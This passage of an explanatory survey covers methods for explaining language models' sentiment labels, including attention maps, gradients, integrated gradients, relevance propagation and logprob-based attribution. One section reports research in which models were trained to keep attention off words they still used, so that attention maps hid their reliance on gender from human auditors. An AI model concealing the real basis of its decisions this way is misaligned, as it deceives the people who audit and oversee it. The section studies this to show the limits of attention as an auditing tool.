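∂m/∂x_t = Σ_j α_j (∂c_j/∂x_t) + Σ_j c_j (∂α_j/∂x_t)

The first sum is the word's effect on the vectors at every position, and the second is its effect on the weights. The map's weight for the word, α_t, appears in only one term of the first sum. Jain and Wallace held the weights fixed when they calculated gradients, which removes the second sum. Leave-one-out includes both effects because it reruns the whole model on the shortened text.

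In other experiments, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights and kept the vectors the same. The model gave one negative IMDb review, which contains the phrase "what a waste of time", a 0.01 probability of being positive. The original map highlighted "waste", but they found another set of weights that highlighted "was" and gave the same probability. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the probability by a median of only 0.006.

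To find such alternatives systematically, they searched for the weights that differed most from the original ones while changing the predicted probability by no more than 0.01. They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and about 0.69 for sets that do not overlap. For many texts, the difference was close to the maximum. They concluded that a heat map of the original weights is misleading, since very different weights would have produced the same prediction.

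The limit of 0.01 allows larger changes in the margin when predictions are confident. Raising a probability from 0.01 to 0.02 adds about 0.7 to the margin, whereas raising it from 0.50 to 0.51 adds only 0.04. Some of the alternative weights may therefore have changed the margin noticeably without coming close to changing the label.

### Removing the top-weighted items

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding test. They asked only whether attention weights identify the vectors that matter to the last attention layer, regardless of which words those vectors came from. Their data included film, Amazon and Yelp reviews, which the models sorted into five or ten rating classes. To remove a vector, they set its weight to zero and rescaled the others to add up to 1.

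In one set of models, the last layer attended to whole sentences. For 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset, removing the top-weighted sentence did not change the label, and neither did removing a random sentence instead. When only one of the two removals changed the label, it was usually the removal of the top-weighted sentence, so the weights were better than chance at identifying sentences that affected the label.

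The rescaling step helps explain why a large weight can matter so little. Removing position j changes the margin by

α_j (m − c_j) / (1 − α_j)

Suppose a review has a margin of −2. One position has a weight of 0.5 and a c_j of −2. Removing it leaves the margin unchanged because the other positions also average −2. Another position has a weight of 0.1 and a c_j of −11, and removing it raises the margin to −1. The map would still show the first position five times as strongly as the second.

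Serrano and Smith then removed items one at a time, starting with the highest weight, until the label changed. They compared this order with a random one, one based on the gradient of the output with respect to each weight, and one based on that gradient multiplied by the weight. In the two-label formula, the gradient with respect to α_j is c_j, the part that the map leaves out. For each of the 16 models with an encoder (a part that mixes information between words before the attention layer), texts where the gradient order changed the label after fewer removals outnumbered texts where the attention order did so by at least 1.6 to 1.

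In both orders, changing the label often required removing a large share of the text, especially in models that attended directly to hundreds of words after a recurrent network. An explanation that needs hundreds of words is of little use to a reader, even if it is accurate. The labels changed much sooner in models where each vector drew only on nearby words, and sooner still in models without any mixing, where attention generally did as well as the gradient or better. If a recurrent network spreads information about "terrible" over all the vectors, removing a few of them leaves that information in the rest. The same redundancy makes it easy to find alternative weights. If every c_j were equal, every set of weights would give the same margin.

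### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the evidence that attention correlates poorly with gradients and leave-one-out scores, but objected to Jain and Wallace's alternative weights. The model had learned its attention weights together with its other parts, but Jain and Wallace replaced them separately for each text with weights that no trained model had produced. This left a great deal of freedom, since an average IMDb review has 179 tokens and therefore 179 weights to adjust, with only one output number to preserve.

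Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention provides an explanation, though not necessarily the only one, writing that "Existence does not entail exclusivity". If a review calls a film both "brilliant" and "moving", either word may be enough for a positive label, and a map that highlights "brilliant" is not wrong because a map that highlights "moving" would also work. Jain and Wallace had conceded that there might be several plausible explanations, but they thought a model should then highlight all of them. Wiegreffe and Pinter's argument answers the objection that another map is possible, but it does not establish that the original map is faithful, which is why they added their own experiments.

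They first checked whether the models needed attention. Giving all positions equal weight lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy, with 1 as the maximum) from 0.831 to 0.822 on SST and from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDb. The difference was even smaller on two news datasets, which they dropped because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They kept SST but called it borderline. They then trained eight models from different random starting points to see how much the weights vary by chance. On SST, the weights varied surprisingly little.

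Next, they trained a whole model to give predictions close to the original's while making its attention weights as different as possible. On IMDb, one model reached a divergence of 0.615 with an F1 score of 0.905. On SST, the divergence could rise almost without limit with almost no loss of accuracy. A properly trained model can therefore produce a different attention map, at least for film reviews, and on this point the reply supports Jain and Wallace.

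Wiegreffe and Pinter's strongest evidence for attention as an explanation comes from giving the weights to a simpler classifier that processes each word separately.

| Source of the weights | F1 on SST | F1 on IMDb |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to have different weights | 0.592 | 0.700 |

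The original weights were the most useful, though by a small margin on SST, and the rival weights were worse than none. Ordinary training therefore tends to put weight on words that indicate sentiment by themselves. But the test measures how useful the weights are to another classifier, and a map can highlight informative words that the original model did not depend on. The rival model labelled IMDb reviews just as accurately as the original, presumably because its vectors carried information from words elsewhere in the review.

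Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention weights explain a decision depends on whether the user wants a plausible or a faithful explanation. They thought their results should make researchers hesitate to treat attention as the only faithful explanation of a decision.

### Models trained to hide the words they use

In the same year, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed that a developer could produce misleading maps on purpose. They chose a set of "impermissible" words and added a penalty to the training objective:

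R = −λ log(1 − a)

Here a is the share of attention on the impermissible words, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, the penalty is about 3.2 for a share of 0.96 and about 0.01 for a share of 0.01. Training therefore strongly pushes the model to put less attention on these words, but the penalty does not prevent the model from using them.

For the sentiment task, they added the opening sentence of a random Wikipedia article to each SST review and made the whole review impermissible. The Wikipedia sentence has no bearing on the film, so a model that ignored the review could only guess. The table compares ordinary training with training at λ = 1. For BERT, the attention figures are the weights from the classification token, averaged over heads.

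| Model | Accuracy without the review | Ordinary training: accuracy / attention on review | With penalty: accuracy / attention on review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings and attention | 48.9% | 70.7% / 48.4% | 48.4% / 8.7% |
| BiLSTM and attention | 49.1% | 76.9% / 77.7% | 61.0% / 0.07% |
| BERT | 50.4% | 90.8% / 59.0% | 90.6% / below 0.001% |

BERT kept nearly all its accuracy while its map showed almost no attention to the review. The two simpler models lost accuracy, and Pruthi and colleagues suspect these models had too few parameters to classify accurately while keeping attention off the review. Because an auditor could look for a single head that still attends to the review, the researchers also tried penalising the head that attended to it most. BERT's accuracy was then 90.2%, and the highest share of attention that any head gave the review had fallen from 96.2% to below 0.01%.

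They found two ways for a model to do this when identifying a person's gender from a biography. A BiLSTM can copy information from a pronoun into the vectors of neighbouring words before the attention layer. It still got more than 99% of biographies right after they set the weights on the pronouns to zero. A model without a recurrent network can't do that, and it made up for the small weights with longer vectors for the pronouns. Kobayashi and colleagues later found the reverse pattern in BERT.

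Pruthi and colleagues also tested whether people would notice. They showed three graduate students short biographies that a BiLSTM had labelled "physician" or "surgeon", with words highlighted according to the attention weights. All versions of the model were about 96% accurate and made some use of gender. For each biography, the students judged whether gender had influenced the prediction. After 50 biographies, they rated how well the highlighted words captured what drove the predictions, on a scale from 1 to 4.

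The students said that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw the original weights, and none when they saw the manipulated ones. They still gave the manipulated highlights an average rating of 2.67, compared with 3.00 for the original. They also saw maps made with Wiegreffe and Pinter's method, which put most of the weight on a single uninformative word. These maps hid the use of gender equally well but were rated only 1.00. Pruthi and colleagues' manipulated maps were more convincing because they still highlighted words such as "medicine".

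Three students are too few to estimate how often people would be fooled, and the task did not involve sentiment. The 66% also does not show that the original map was accurate, because nobody measured which individual predictions depended on gender. Even so, the result gives auditors good reason to be wary of attention maps supplied by a model's developer.

### Why not use gradients?

By 2020, tests of attention relied on comparisons with gradients and deletion. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) asked why anyone who trusts those measures enough to test attention against them would not use them directly. They pointed out that the goal of most papers in the dispute was to find which input words mattered most to a prediction, usually for a developer who needs a faithful answer. Saliency methods, their term for methods that score each input word's effect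 on the output, are designed to do this. These methods usually cover the whole path from the input words to the chosen output, whereas an attention weight covers one step, at which the vectors may already contain information from several words.

The practical advantages of attention are small. The model already computes attention weights when it makes a prediction, but getting a gradient takes only about one line of code and one backward pass. Bastings and Filippova did not endorse any particular method, and they listed problems with saliency too. Deleting a word can create a text unlike anything in the training data, so the probability may drop because the text is strange, not because the word is missing. A list of scores per word also can't fully explain a prediction that depends on combinations of words.

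They accepted that attention is worth studying for other purposes, such as finding out what individual heads do, and that it can help people with a task. In one study they cited, people worked faster with attention trained on human guidance than with random or ordinary attention. But their argument is hard to answer when the goal is to find which words made a review negative. A defender of attention would have to show that it does something for this purpose that the gradient does not.

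### Attempts to train faithful attention

Other researchers tried to improve the weights. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists several approaches, including guided training, attention that gives many words a weight of exactly zero, and training objectives that tie each vector more closely to its own word.

Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, used guided training for a model that decides how one person or thing in a sentence feels about or affects another. In "I respect my collaborator", the source is "I", the target is "my collaborator", and annotators had marked "respect" as the reason for the positive label. They added a term to the training objective that penalises differences between the model's attention and the annotators' marks. Performance improved by 4 to 8 points, and a small number of marked sentences was enough for half of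 the gain.

This is almost the same technique as Pruthi and colleagues', but it has the opposite purpose. Since training can move weights away from words a model uses, it might also move them onto words the model does not use. Agreement with the annotators therefore makes the map more plausible but does not show that it is faithful. To test faithfulness, Zhong and colleagues masked each word in turn to find the one that most influenced the prediction, then counted how far down the attention ranking a person would have to go to find it. If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the influential word is third, the person needs three "probes" and passes over 0.8 of the total weight. They report that, by these measures, ordinary attention was not faithful but attention trained on concise marks was.

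Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, changed the model instead of guiding it with human marks. They gave each word in the vocabulary a learned score s that does not depend on context and multiplied it into the weighted sum:

c = Σ_i h_i α_i s_i

In this formula, h_i is the vector at position i and c is the vector that goes to the classifier. The modification was meant to reduce the effect of mixing between words. They tested it with five encoders, including BERT with an extra attention layer on top, on SST, IMDb and three other datasets. One test measured how often the label changed after they deleted the word that a method ranked highest. With dot-product attention, the modification raised this share from 8.2% to between 11.3% and 12.6%, depending on the version, when words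 were ranked by the weight multiplied by its gradient. When words were ranked by the raw weights, it lowered the share from 5.4% to between 4.3% and 4.8%.

The change improved rankings that use gradients but made the ordinary attention map slightly worse. This makes sense because part of each word's importance now lies in s, which a map of α leaves out. One version of the new score also lowered BERT's F1 score on SST from 0.91 to 0.85, although most other F1 scores hardly changed. Both repairs require retraining, so neither helps a user explain a label from an existing chatbot.

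### Which arguments apply to large language models

The figures from the BiLSTM experiments do not carry over to large language models. Jain and Wallace could change one row of weights and keep every vector fixed because only a small classifier came after the attention layer. In a model with dozens of layers, changing the weights in an early layer also changes the vectors and weights in later ones. Serrano and Smith tested only the last attention layer of each model and warned that models with several heads might behave differently.

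The finding that attention is almost unnecessary does not apply to large language models either. A BiLSTM has a recurrent network to combine "not" with "good", so equal attention weights barely lower its performance on SST. BERT and GPT-2 can combine the words only through their attention heads. The effect of equal weights also depends on the task. In a translation model that Pruthi and colleagues tested, they lowered the quality score from 24.4 to 18.5. Because large language models need attention, they pass the minimum test that Wiegreffe and Pinter set, but a map of one row of attention weights may still not explain a model's label.

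The objections about mixing and missing vectors apply. Mixing becomes a bigger problem with more layers, as the nearly uniform weights that Abnar and Zuidema found in upper layers suggest. Pruthi and colleagues' result also holds for a BERT model with 12 layers of 12 heads, although they blocked attention between the review and the Wikipedia sentence to stop the model from copying information from one to the other. An ordinary BERT has no such block, so hiding the use of a word should be easier.

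Two papers from 2026 compare attention with the behaviour of current language models, though not on sentiment. *Semantic Gravity Wells* studies instructions that forbid a model to use a particular word. Where the pull towards the forbidden word was strongest, "Do not" received an average attention weight of 0.006 both when the model obeyed and when it failed. The forbidden word received 0.012 in successes and 0.011 in failures. Someone looking at these averages could not have told whether the negation had worked, and the same question arises when a model classifies "not good". But the averages cover all heads and layers, so they could hide a few heads whose attention does differ between successes and failures.

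*Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how much attention each of five kinds of inserted text received and how each affected the model's behaviour. The kind that received the most attention had no effect. Only one kind had an effect, and another received nearly the same attention without producing it. The comparison uses 36 matched cases and one layer, averaged over heads, so it is weak evidence about attention in general, but it does give an example from a recent model of heavily attended text that made no difference.

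Some researchers still use attention as an explanation. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) does so for a model that predicts which laws are relevant to a court case, and repeats Wiegreffe and Pinter's argument that an explanation need not be exclusive. It also tests the explanation by removing the sentences with the most attention and checking whether the prediction changes. This test can support the explanation in a particular case, but the evidence then comes from the removal, which could equally be applied to a ranking from any other method.

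## Attribution by gradients and by relevance propagation

A gradient measures how the polarity margin would change if the numbers in a token's embedding changed slightly. Unlike an attention weight, it reflects the whole computation from the word to the label. However, it describes only the effect of tiny changes, and a reader usually wants to know how the whole word affected the decision.

### Saliency and input times gradient

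Let x_t be the embedding of token t, and g_t the gradient of the margin m with respect to it. The gradient has as many numbers as the embedding. For a small change δ in the embedding,

m(x_t + δ) ≈ m(x_t) + g_t · δ

A heat map needs one number per token. The two simplest ways to get it are

Saliency: s_t = ‖g_t‖

Input times gradient: s_t = g_t · x_t

Saliency is the length of the gradient, so it shows how sensitive the margin is to a token but has no sign. The dot product g_t · x_t keeps the sign, and it equals the fall in the margin that the formula predicts when δ = −x_t, which moves the embedding to zero. The prediction can be far off because this is not a small change.

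Suppose embeddings have only two numbers and the gradient is (1.5, −0.5) for both of these words:

| Word | Embedding | Saliency | Input times gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| "charming" | (2, 1) | 1.58 | +2.5 |
| "dull" | (−2, 1) | 1.58 | −3.5 |

Some versions of input times gradient lose the sign again. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and takes the length of the result, which is 3.04 for both words. Anyone who wants a red and green heat map therefore has to check which version the software uses.

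Both scores can also be noisy. In deep networks, the gradient may change erratically between nearly identical inputs, a problem known as gradient shattering. One remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradients over many copies of the input, each with random noise added.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

A word can matter even if the gradient is zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a function of one number:

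F(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The function F rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so saliency and input times gradient are both 0, even though F is higher there than at x = 0. Something similar can happen in a review that calls a film "superb, moving and masterful". If a unit in the network responds to praise and one of these words is enough to bring it to its maximum, the gradient through that unit is zero for all three words.

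Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, measures the gradient at many points between a baseline x′ and the actual input x:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα

Here i indexes a single number in an embedding, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. A token's signed score is the sum of the results for all the numbers in its embedding. In the example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the change in F.

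Software approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps. If the software counts the slope at the corner as zero, the result for the example is 0.9 with 20 equal steps and 0.993 with 300. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the correct total, but they used 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation model.

### Completeness and the choice of baseline

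They could check this because integrated gradients have a property called completeness:

Σ_i IG_i = F(x) − F(x′)

The scores add up to the difference between the output for the text and the output for the baseline. If they do not, the calculation needs more steps. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that this property, called completeness, also gives meaning to the size and sign of a score. A score of +1.2 for "charming" means that the method assigns 1.2 points of the difference in margin to that word.

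Completeness fixes the sum of the words' attributions but not each word's share. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients assign the whole change of 1 to the first number, whereas Shapley values, which average over the orders in which the inputs can be added, assign half to each. Both results satisfy completeness, and the researchers call the choice between them somewhat subjective.

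For text, the baseline might be a padding token at every position, an "unknown" token, or a vector of zeros. The table shows how this choice affects the attributions for the review "Slow but charming", using invented numbers and a model that adds up one contribution per position. The three words contribute −1.0, +0.2 and +3.0, so the margin is +2.2. A padding token contributes −0.5 and an unknown token +0.4.

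| Baseline | Margin of the baseline | "Slow" | "but" | "charming" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | 0 | −1.0 | +0.2 | +3.0 | +2.2 |
| Padding | −1.5 | −0.5 | +0.7 | +3.5 | +3.7 |
| Unknown token | +1.2 | −1.4 | −0.2 | +2.6 | +1.0 |

All three rows are complete, yet "but" turns from positive to negative, and the share of "slow" nearly triples between the second row and the third. The model and the review are the same in every row, and only the comparison changes. The padding row explains why the model scores this review as more positive than a string of padding, which it scores as slightly negative. In a real model the shifts would also differ from word to word, because the effect of each word depends on the others.

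Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero and no signal of its own. For a polarity margin, that means a text on which the model is undecided. They found that the zero vector worked well for text, although no word has that embedding. They explain that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so the zero vector corresponds to a word with no importance. One can also average over several random baselines. According to *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024), the scores then add up to the output minus the average output of the baselines, so the result depends less on any single baseline but is harder to describe.

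The zero vector seems to work less well as a baseline in large decoders. When Liu and colleagues applied integrated gradients to LLaMA-3.2 1B, the early tokens got very high scores and "Columbia", the word that mattered for the meaning, hardly stood out. They traced this to the start of the path. At α ≈ 0.01 the input is almost blank, unlike anything the model saw in training, and the attention sink concentrates the gradient on the first positions. The gradients there are also unusually large, so they dominate the integral. Normalisation probably makes the gradients larger, because it rescales every vector to a standard size, so a small change to a very short vector has a large effect. Further along the path, the highest scores often went to function words such as "and". This diagnosis rests on one sentence, but taking more steps cannot solve the problem it identifies.

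### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) avoids the path between two inputs. It starts with the output, such as the polarity margin, and passes it back through the network one layer at a time until it reaches the words. The amount that a unit receives on the way is called its relevance. Suppose unit j adds up contributions z_ij = x_i w_ij from the units below it, where x_i is a unit's value and w_ij the weight of the connection. The basic rule divides the relevance of j in proportion to these contributions:

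R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) R_j

If two units contribute +3 and −1 to j, and j has a relevance of 2, they receive +3 and −1, which still add up to 2. Conservation means that the relevances in every layer add up to the same number, so the final word scores add up to the margin, and the method needs no baseline text.

The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. With +3 and −2.9, the total is only 0.1, and the two units receive +60 and −58. A common remedy, described in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026), adds a small number ε to the denominator. With ε = 0.1, the units receive +30 and −29. These scores are smaller, but they add up to 1 instead of 2, so half of the relevance is lost.

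Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different scores for two networks that always produce the same output. One of their examples compares

f = max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂))

g = max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂))

For x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both functions return 1. If the constants receive no relevance, LRP gives the inputs +1.5 and −0.5 in f but +2 and −1 in g. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline give +1.5 and −0.5 in both. Training might produce either version by chance, so the difference in LRP scores is hard to defend if they are meant to describe only how the output depends on the words. The difference matters less to someone who wants to know how a particular network computes its output.

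### Softmax, products and normalisation

LRP was developed for image classifiers. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted it to a translation model to find out which attention heads mattered, but did not trace relevance back to the input words. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) explain in *AttnLRP* that later attempts to do so ran into three operations that the basic LRP rule does not fit.

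The softmax's output is not a sum of separate contributions from its inputs. If two dot products are 2 and 0, the first attention weight is 0.88. Multiplying each dot product by the gradient of that weight with respect to it accounts for 0.21 in total, which leaves 0.67 unattributed.

Attention also multiplies weights by values, and both depend on the text. If a weight of 0.2 multiplies a value with an effect of +2, the product is 0.4. Input times gradient assigns 0.4 to the weight and another 0.4 to the value, so the attributions sum to 0.8, twice the product. Halving each attribution would bring the sum back to 0.4.

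Layer normalisation has the opposite problem. A simplified version divides a vector by its length, which turns (3, 4) into (0.6, 0.8). The gradient of the first output is (0.128, −0.096). Multiplying it by the inputs gives +0.384 and −0.384, so a relevance of 0.6 becomes a total of zero. The two values cancel because doubling the whole vector would not change the output.

In 2022 Ali and colleagues proposed a simple fix for this. They stop relevance from flowing back through the softmax and the normalisation, so the attention weights and the divisor count as constants. In the normalisation example, the first input gets 3 × 1/5 = 0.6 and the second gets nothing, so the total is preserved. In the product, the value gets the whole 0.4. Achtibat and colleagues consider this a considerable improvement on earlier versions. However, a word gets no credit for redirecting attention, so if "not" changes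 the label mainly by making a head attend to a different position, its score will be too low. Early code based on this approach also left out the feed-forward parts, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025).

AttnLRP lets relevance pass through these operations instead. Achtibat and colleagues approximate each one with a straight line near the current input and divide the relevance according to the slopes:

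R_i←j = J_ji x_i R_j / f_j(x)

J_ji is the slope of output j with respect to input i. For a softmax with weights s, adding up over the outputs gives

R_i = x_i (R′_i − s_i Σ_j R′_j)

where R′ is the relevance arriving from above. Part of the relevance can now reach the dot products, and through them the words that influenced where the head attended. What the straight line does not account for goes to a constant term. Conservation holds only if that term counts as an extra input, so the word scores by themselves need not add up to the margin.

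In practice, AttnLRP takes about as long to compute as an ordinary gradient. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) expresses AttnLRP as the input multiplied by a modified gradient, with different backward rules at the attention and normalisation layers. The AttnLRP group's software library, LXT, includes an example for LLaMA models and a slower version that follows the mathematics explicitly.

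### Attention weighted by gradients

Attention rollout produces the same map for "positive" and "negative". Chefer and colleagues proposed a solution in 2021, which was to weight the attention maps by gradients before combining the layers. The gradient of the margin with respect to an attention weight shows whether more attention at that point would make the label more positive, so the result depends on the label. Their first version also used relevance scores. A later one dropped them and kept only the positive part of attention times gradient:

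Ā = mean over heads of max(0, ∇A ⊙ A)

The operator ⊙ multiplies each weight in the attention matrix A by its gradient in ∇A. *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (2024) builds on the first version, using a mask to emphasise relevance from heads it identifies as important.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, present a related method for decoders, called Grad-ELLM. For each layer, it calculates

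H_i = ReLU(Σ_c w_c λ_i v_ic)

Here v_i is the value vector at position i, and c indexes its entries. The weight w_c is the gradient of the chosen label's logit with respect to entry c of the attention output at the final position. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If the formula omitted ReLU and λ_i were the attention weight, it would be the signed score from the earlier "not good" example, where "good" contributed +0.4 to the margin and "not" contributed −0.8.

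Rectification removes the evidence against the label being explained. A map for "positive" would score "good" at 0.4 and leave "not" blank, even though "not" decides the label. A map for "negative" would score "not" at 0.8 and leave "good" blank, so neither map shows that the two words have opposite effects. The loss is greater in a mixed review. If praise adds 5.0 to the margin and criticism subtracts 4.9, the map for "positive" looks the same as it would for a review with the same praise and no criticism. A user can recover some of the missing information by comparing the maps for the two labels.

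Grad-ELLM also replaces the softmax weights with dot products rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Huang and Chan did this to avoid maps that highlight only a few tokens. In the "not good" example, the dot products of 1.95, 0.69 and 0 become weights of 1, 0.35 and 0. "Not" now has a weight of zero, so it gets no score on either map, however strong its value vector. In a long review this happens only to the token with the lowest dot product, but the scores no longer measure what the head contributed.

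The method takes 0.32 seconds for an IMDb review with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 6.45 seconds for integrated gradients. It adds up the scores from several layers. Huang and Chan chose the number of layers separately for each model and dataset, using the number that did best on their faithfulness measures. A user with other texts would have to choose again.

Grad-ELLM was tested on sentiment with 2,000 texts each from SST-2 and IMDb. In one negative IMDb review, it highlighted the phrase "very little positive", while other methods tended to highlight "positive" or a word next to it. This is encouraging, but the model's layers mix information between positions, so the map cannot show which of the three words supplied the negative content.

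### Explaining the label of a prompted decoder

A prompted decoder can output any token in its vocabulary, so the user has to decide which output to explain. Explaining only the logit for "Positive" gives high scores to tokens that make any label more likely. Suppose the prompt ends in "Sentiment:", which adds 4.0 to the logit for "Positive" and 3.9 to the logit for "Negative". "Sentiment:" then scores 4.0 if the target is the "Positive" logit, but only 0.1 if the target is the margin between the two logits. Using the margin doesn't require an extra gradient calculation, since the software can subtract one logit from the other first.

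The target tokens must also match what the model writes. "Positive" and "positive" are usually different tokens with different logits. Huang and Chan had to add to their Llama prompts the marker that opens the assistant's turn, because otherwise the model might not have answered in the required format.

Their instruction tells the model to answer with "the single word Positive or Negative", so both label words are part of the input. They may get high scores because the model can copy its answer from them. Those scores may be correct, but they don't show which words of the review mattered. To find that out, a user of integrated gradients can keep the instruction fixed and replace only the review with the baseline. If the margin is +2.0 with the review and −1.0 with a blank instead, the scores of the review's words add up to the difference, +3.0. Sundararajan and colleagues similarly left the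 start and end markers unchanged in the baseline for their translation model.

In long prompts, gradient scores also spread over text unrelated to the answer. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues hid a password in irrelevant text and asked the model for it. With 4,000 tokens, saliency and input times gradient did little better or worse than giving every token the same score. In a heat map from another method, much of the colour fell on punctuation and words such as "the". The test counts the instruction and the question as relevant, so it would not detect a method that scored them too highly.

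If the model writes out its reasoning before the label, a gradient calculated from the label treats that reasoning as fixed input. A phrase in the review may have led the model to write "the reviewer is disappointed", which then led to the label. The gradient attribution includes the effect of "disappointed" but omits the phrase's indirect effect through that written reasoning.

All these methods need the model's weights or internal values, so they can't be used on models available only through a company's interface. They also need memory to keep the results from every layer until the backward pass. Methods that use complete attention maps need the most memory. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, the maps take up about 0.33 gigabytes for a 400-token prompt and about 33 gigabytes for 4,000 tokens, at two bytes per weight. Their gradients need as much again. Grad-ELLM needs only the row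 for the final position. Integrated gradients can process the steps in small batches, which saves memory but takes longer. Huang and Chan used 16 steps in batches of 8 on a graphics card with 48 gigabytes.

### Jacobian Scopes

Jacobian Scopes, introduced by Liu and colleagues, generalise saliency. If y is the decoder's final vector, the matrix J_t contains the slopes of y with respect to the embedding of token t. The score is

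Influence_t = ‖vᵀJ_t‖

where v is a direction in the space of final vectors. Semantic Scope uses the output weights of one target token, which makes it the same as saliency for that token's logit. Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small change in y alters the whole set of probabilities most. Temperature Scope uses the direction of y itself, to find the tokens that affect how confident the model is. Each needs only one backward pass, and in one example this took 0.027 seconds, less than the 0.069 seconds for the forward pass.

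For a sentiment label, the natural choice of v is the difference between the output weights for "Positive" and "Negative", which gives the saliency of the polarity margin. Fisher Scope leads to the same result when these two tokens have practically all the probability. With p as the probability of "Positive", and w₊ and w₋ as the two sets of output weights, the matrix from which Fisher Scope takes its direction reduces to

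F = p(1 − p)(w₊ − w₋)(w₊ − w₋)ᵀ

Its only important direction is w₊ − w₋. The method therefore adds little for a two-way label, although it may help with prompts that allow many answers.

All three scores are lengths, so a Jacobian Scope can show that the label is sensitive to "forgettable", but not in which direction. Liu and colleagues tested the method on six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. They had the models predict the last word of a story passage and translate from German to English, but did not test the method on sentiment.

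### Attention Bias Optimization

Zhang and colleagues propose a method that changes the model's attention and observes the result. Attention Bias Optimization (ABO) adds a number α_j to every dot product with the key of token j, in all heads and layers. It then searches for the values that minimise

L(α) = −log p(target | x, α) + λ Σ_j σ(α_j)

The first term rewards values that make the target token more likely. The second penalises large values, where λ sets the strength of the penalty and σ maps each value into the range from 0 to 1. The final values are the scores.

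In the "not good" example, adding 1 to the dot product for "not" raises its weight from 0.10 to 0.23 and moves the margin from −0.4 to about −1.5. If the target is "negative", "not" gets a high score. If the target is "positive", "not" gets a low score, but so does an irrelevant word, because the penalty lowers both scores. As with rectified methods, a low score alone does not identify evidence against the label.

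ABO measures what would happen if the model's attention to a token increased, which may differ from the token's effect in the original calculation. For example, Zhang and colleagues took 50 mathematics problems that a model had got wrong by misreading an important word, such as "remaining", and increased its attention to words they had selected by hand. The model then solved 45 of the problems. If the correct answer were the target, ABO could give such a word a high score even though the model had originally overlooked it.

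One test of the method used sentiment to steer generated text rather than to explain a label. Zhang and colleagues took 5,000 neutral prompts, replaced the highest-scoring token in each with "negative" or "positive", and had a classifier judge what Mistral-7B wrote next. Inserting "negative" raised the share of negative texts from 53.6% to 89.7%, and inserting "positive" raised the share of positive texts from 46.4% to 81.5%. Replacing tokens chosen by other attribution methods had smaller effects. They did not compare these results with replacing a random token, so it is unclear how much of the change came simply from having the inserted word in the prompt. The search also has to run separately for every text, and its results can vary between runs.

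## Attribution from outputs alone: removing words, Shapley values and the model's own account

Users of a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 cannot compute gradients or draw attention maps. They can only change the text, send it again and compare the answers, which is enough for several attribution methods. Most of these methods remove words from the text and record how the polarity margin changes. The simplest method is to ask the model which words mattered.

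### What the providers return

Removing words works best if the model returns probabilities as well as a label. Providers report the natural logarithms of these probabilities, called log-probabilities or logprobs. The polarity margin is the logprob of "Positive" minus the logprob of "Negative".

*Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) demonstrated this when Google added logprobs to its Gemini models on the Vertex AI cloud platform. Users could get the logprob of the chosen token and of up to 20 alternatives. In an illustrative output for "I am not sure if I really like this restaurant a lot", "Neutral" has a logprob of −0.0214, "Positive" −4.8219 and "Negative" −5.6293. The polarity margin is therefore about +0.81, but the model answers "Neutral", which leads "Positive" by 4.80.

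Access has narrowed since then. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can request logprobs only if they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface that lets programs written for OpenAI's models use Claude. The interface ignores requests for logprobs and leaves that part of the response empty.

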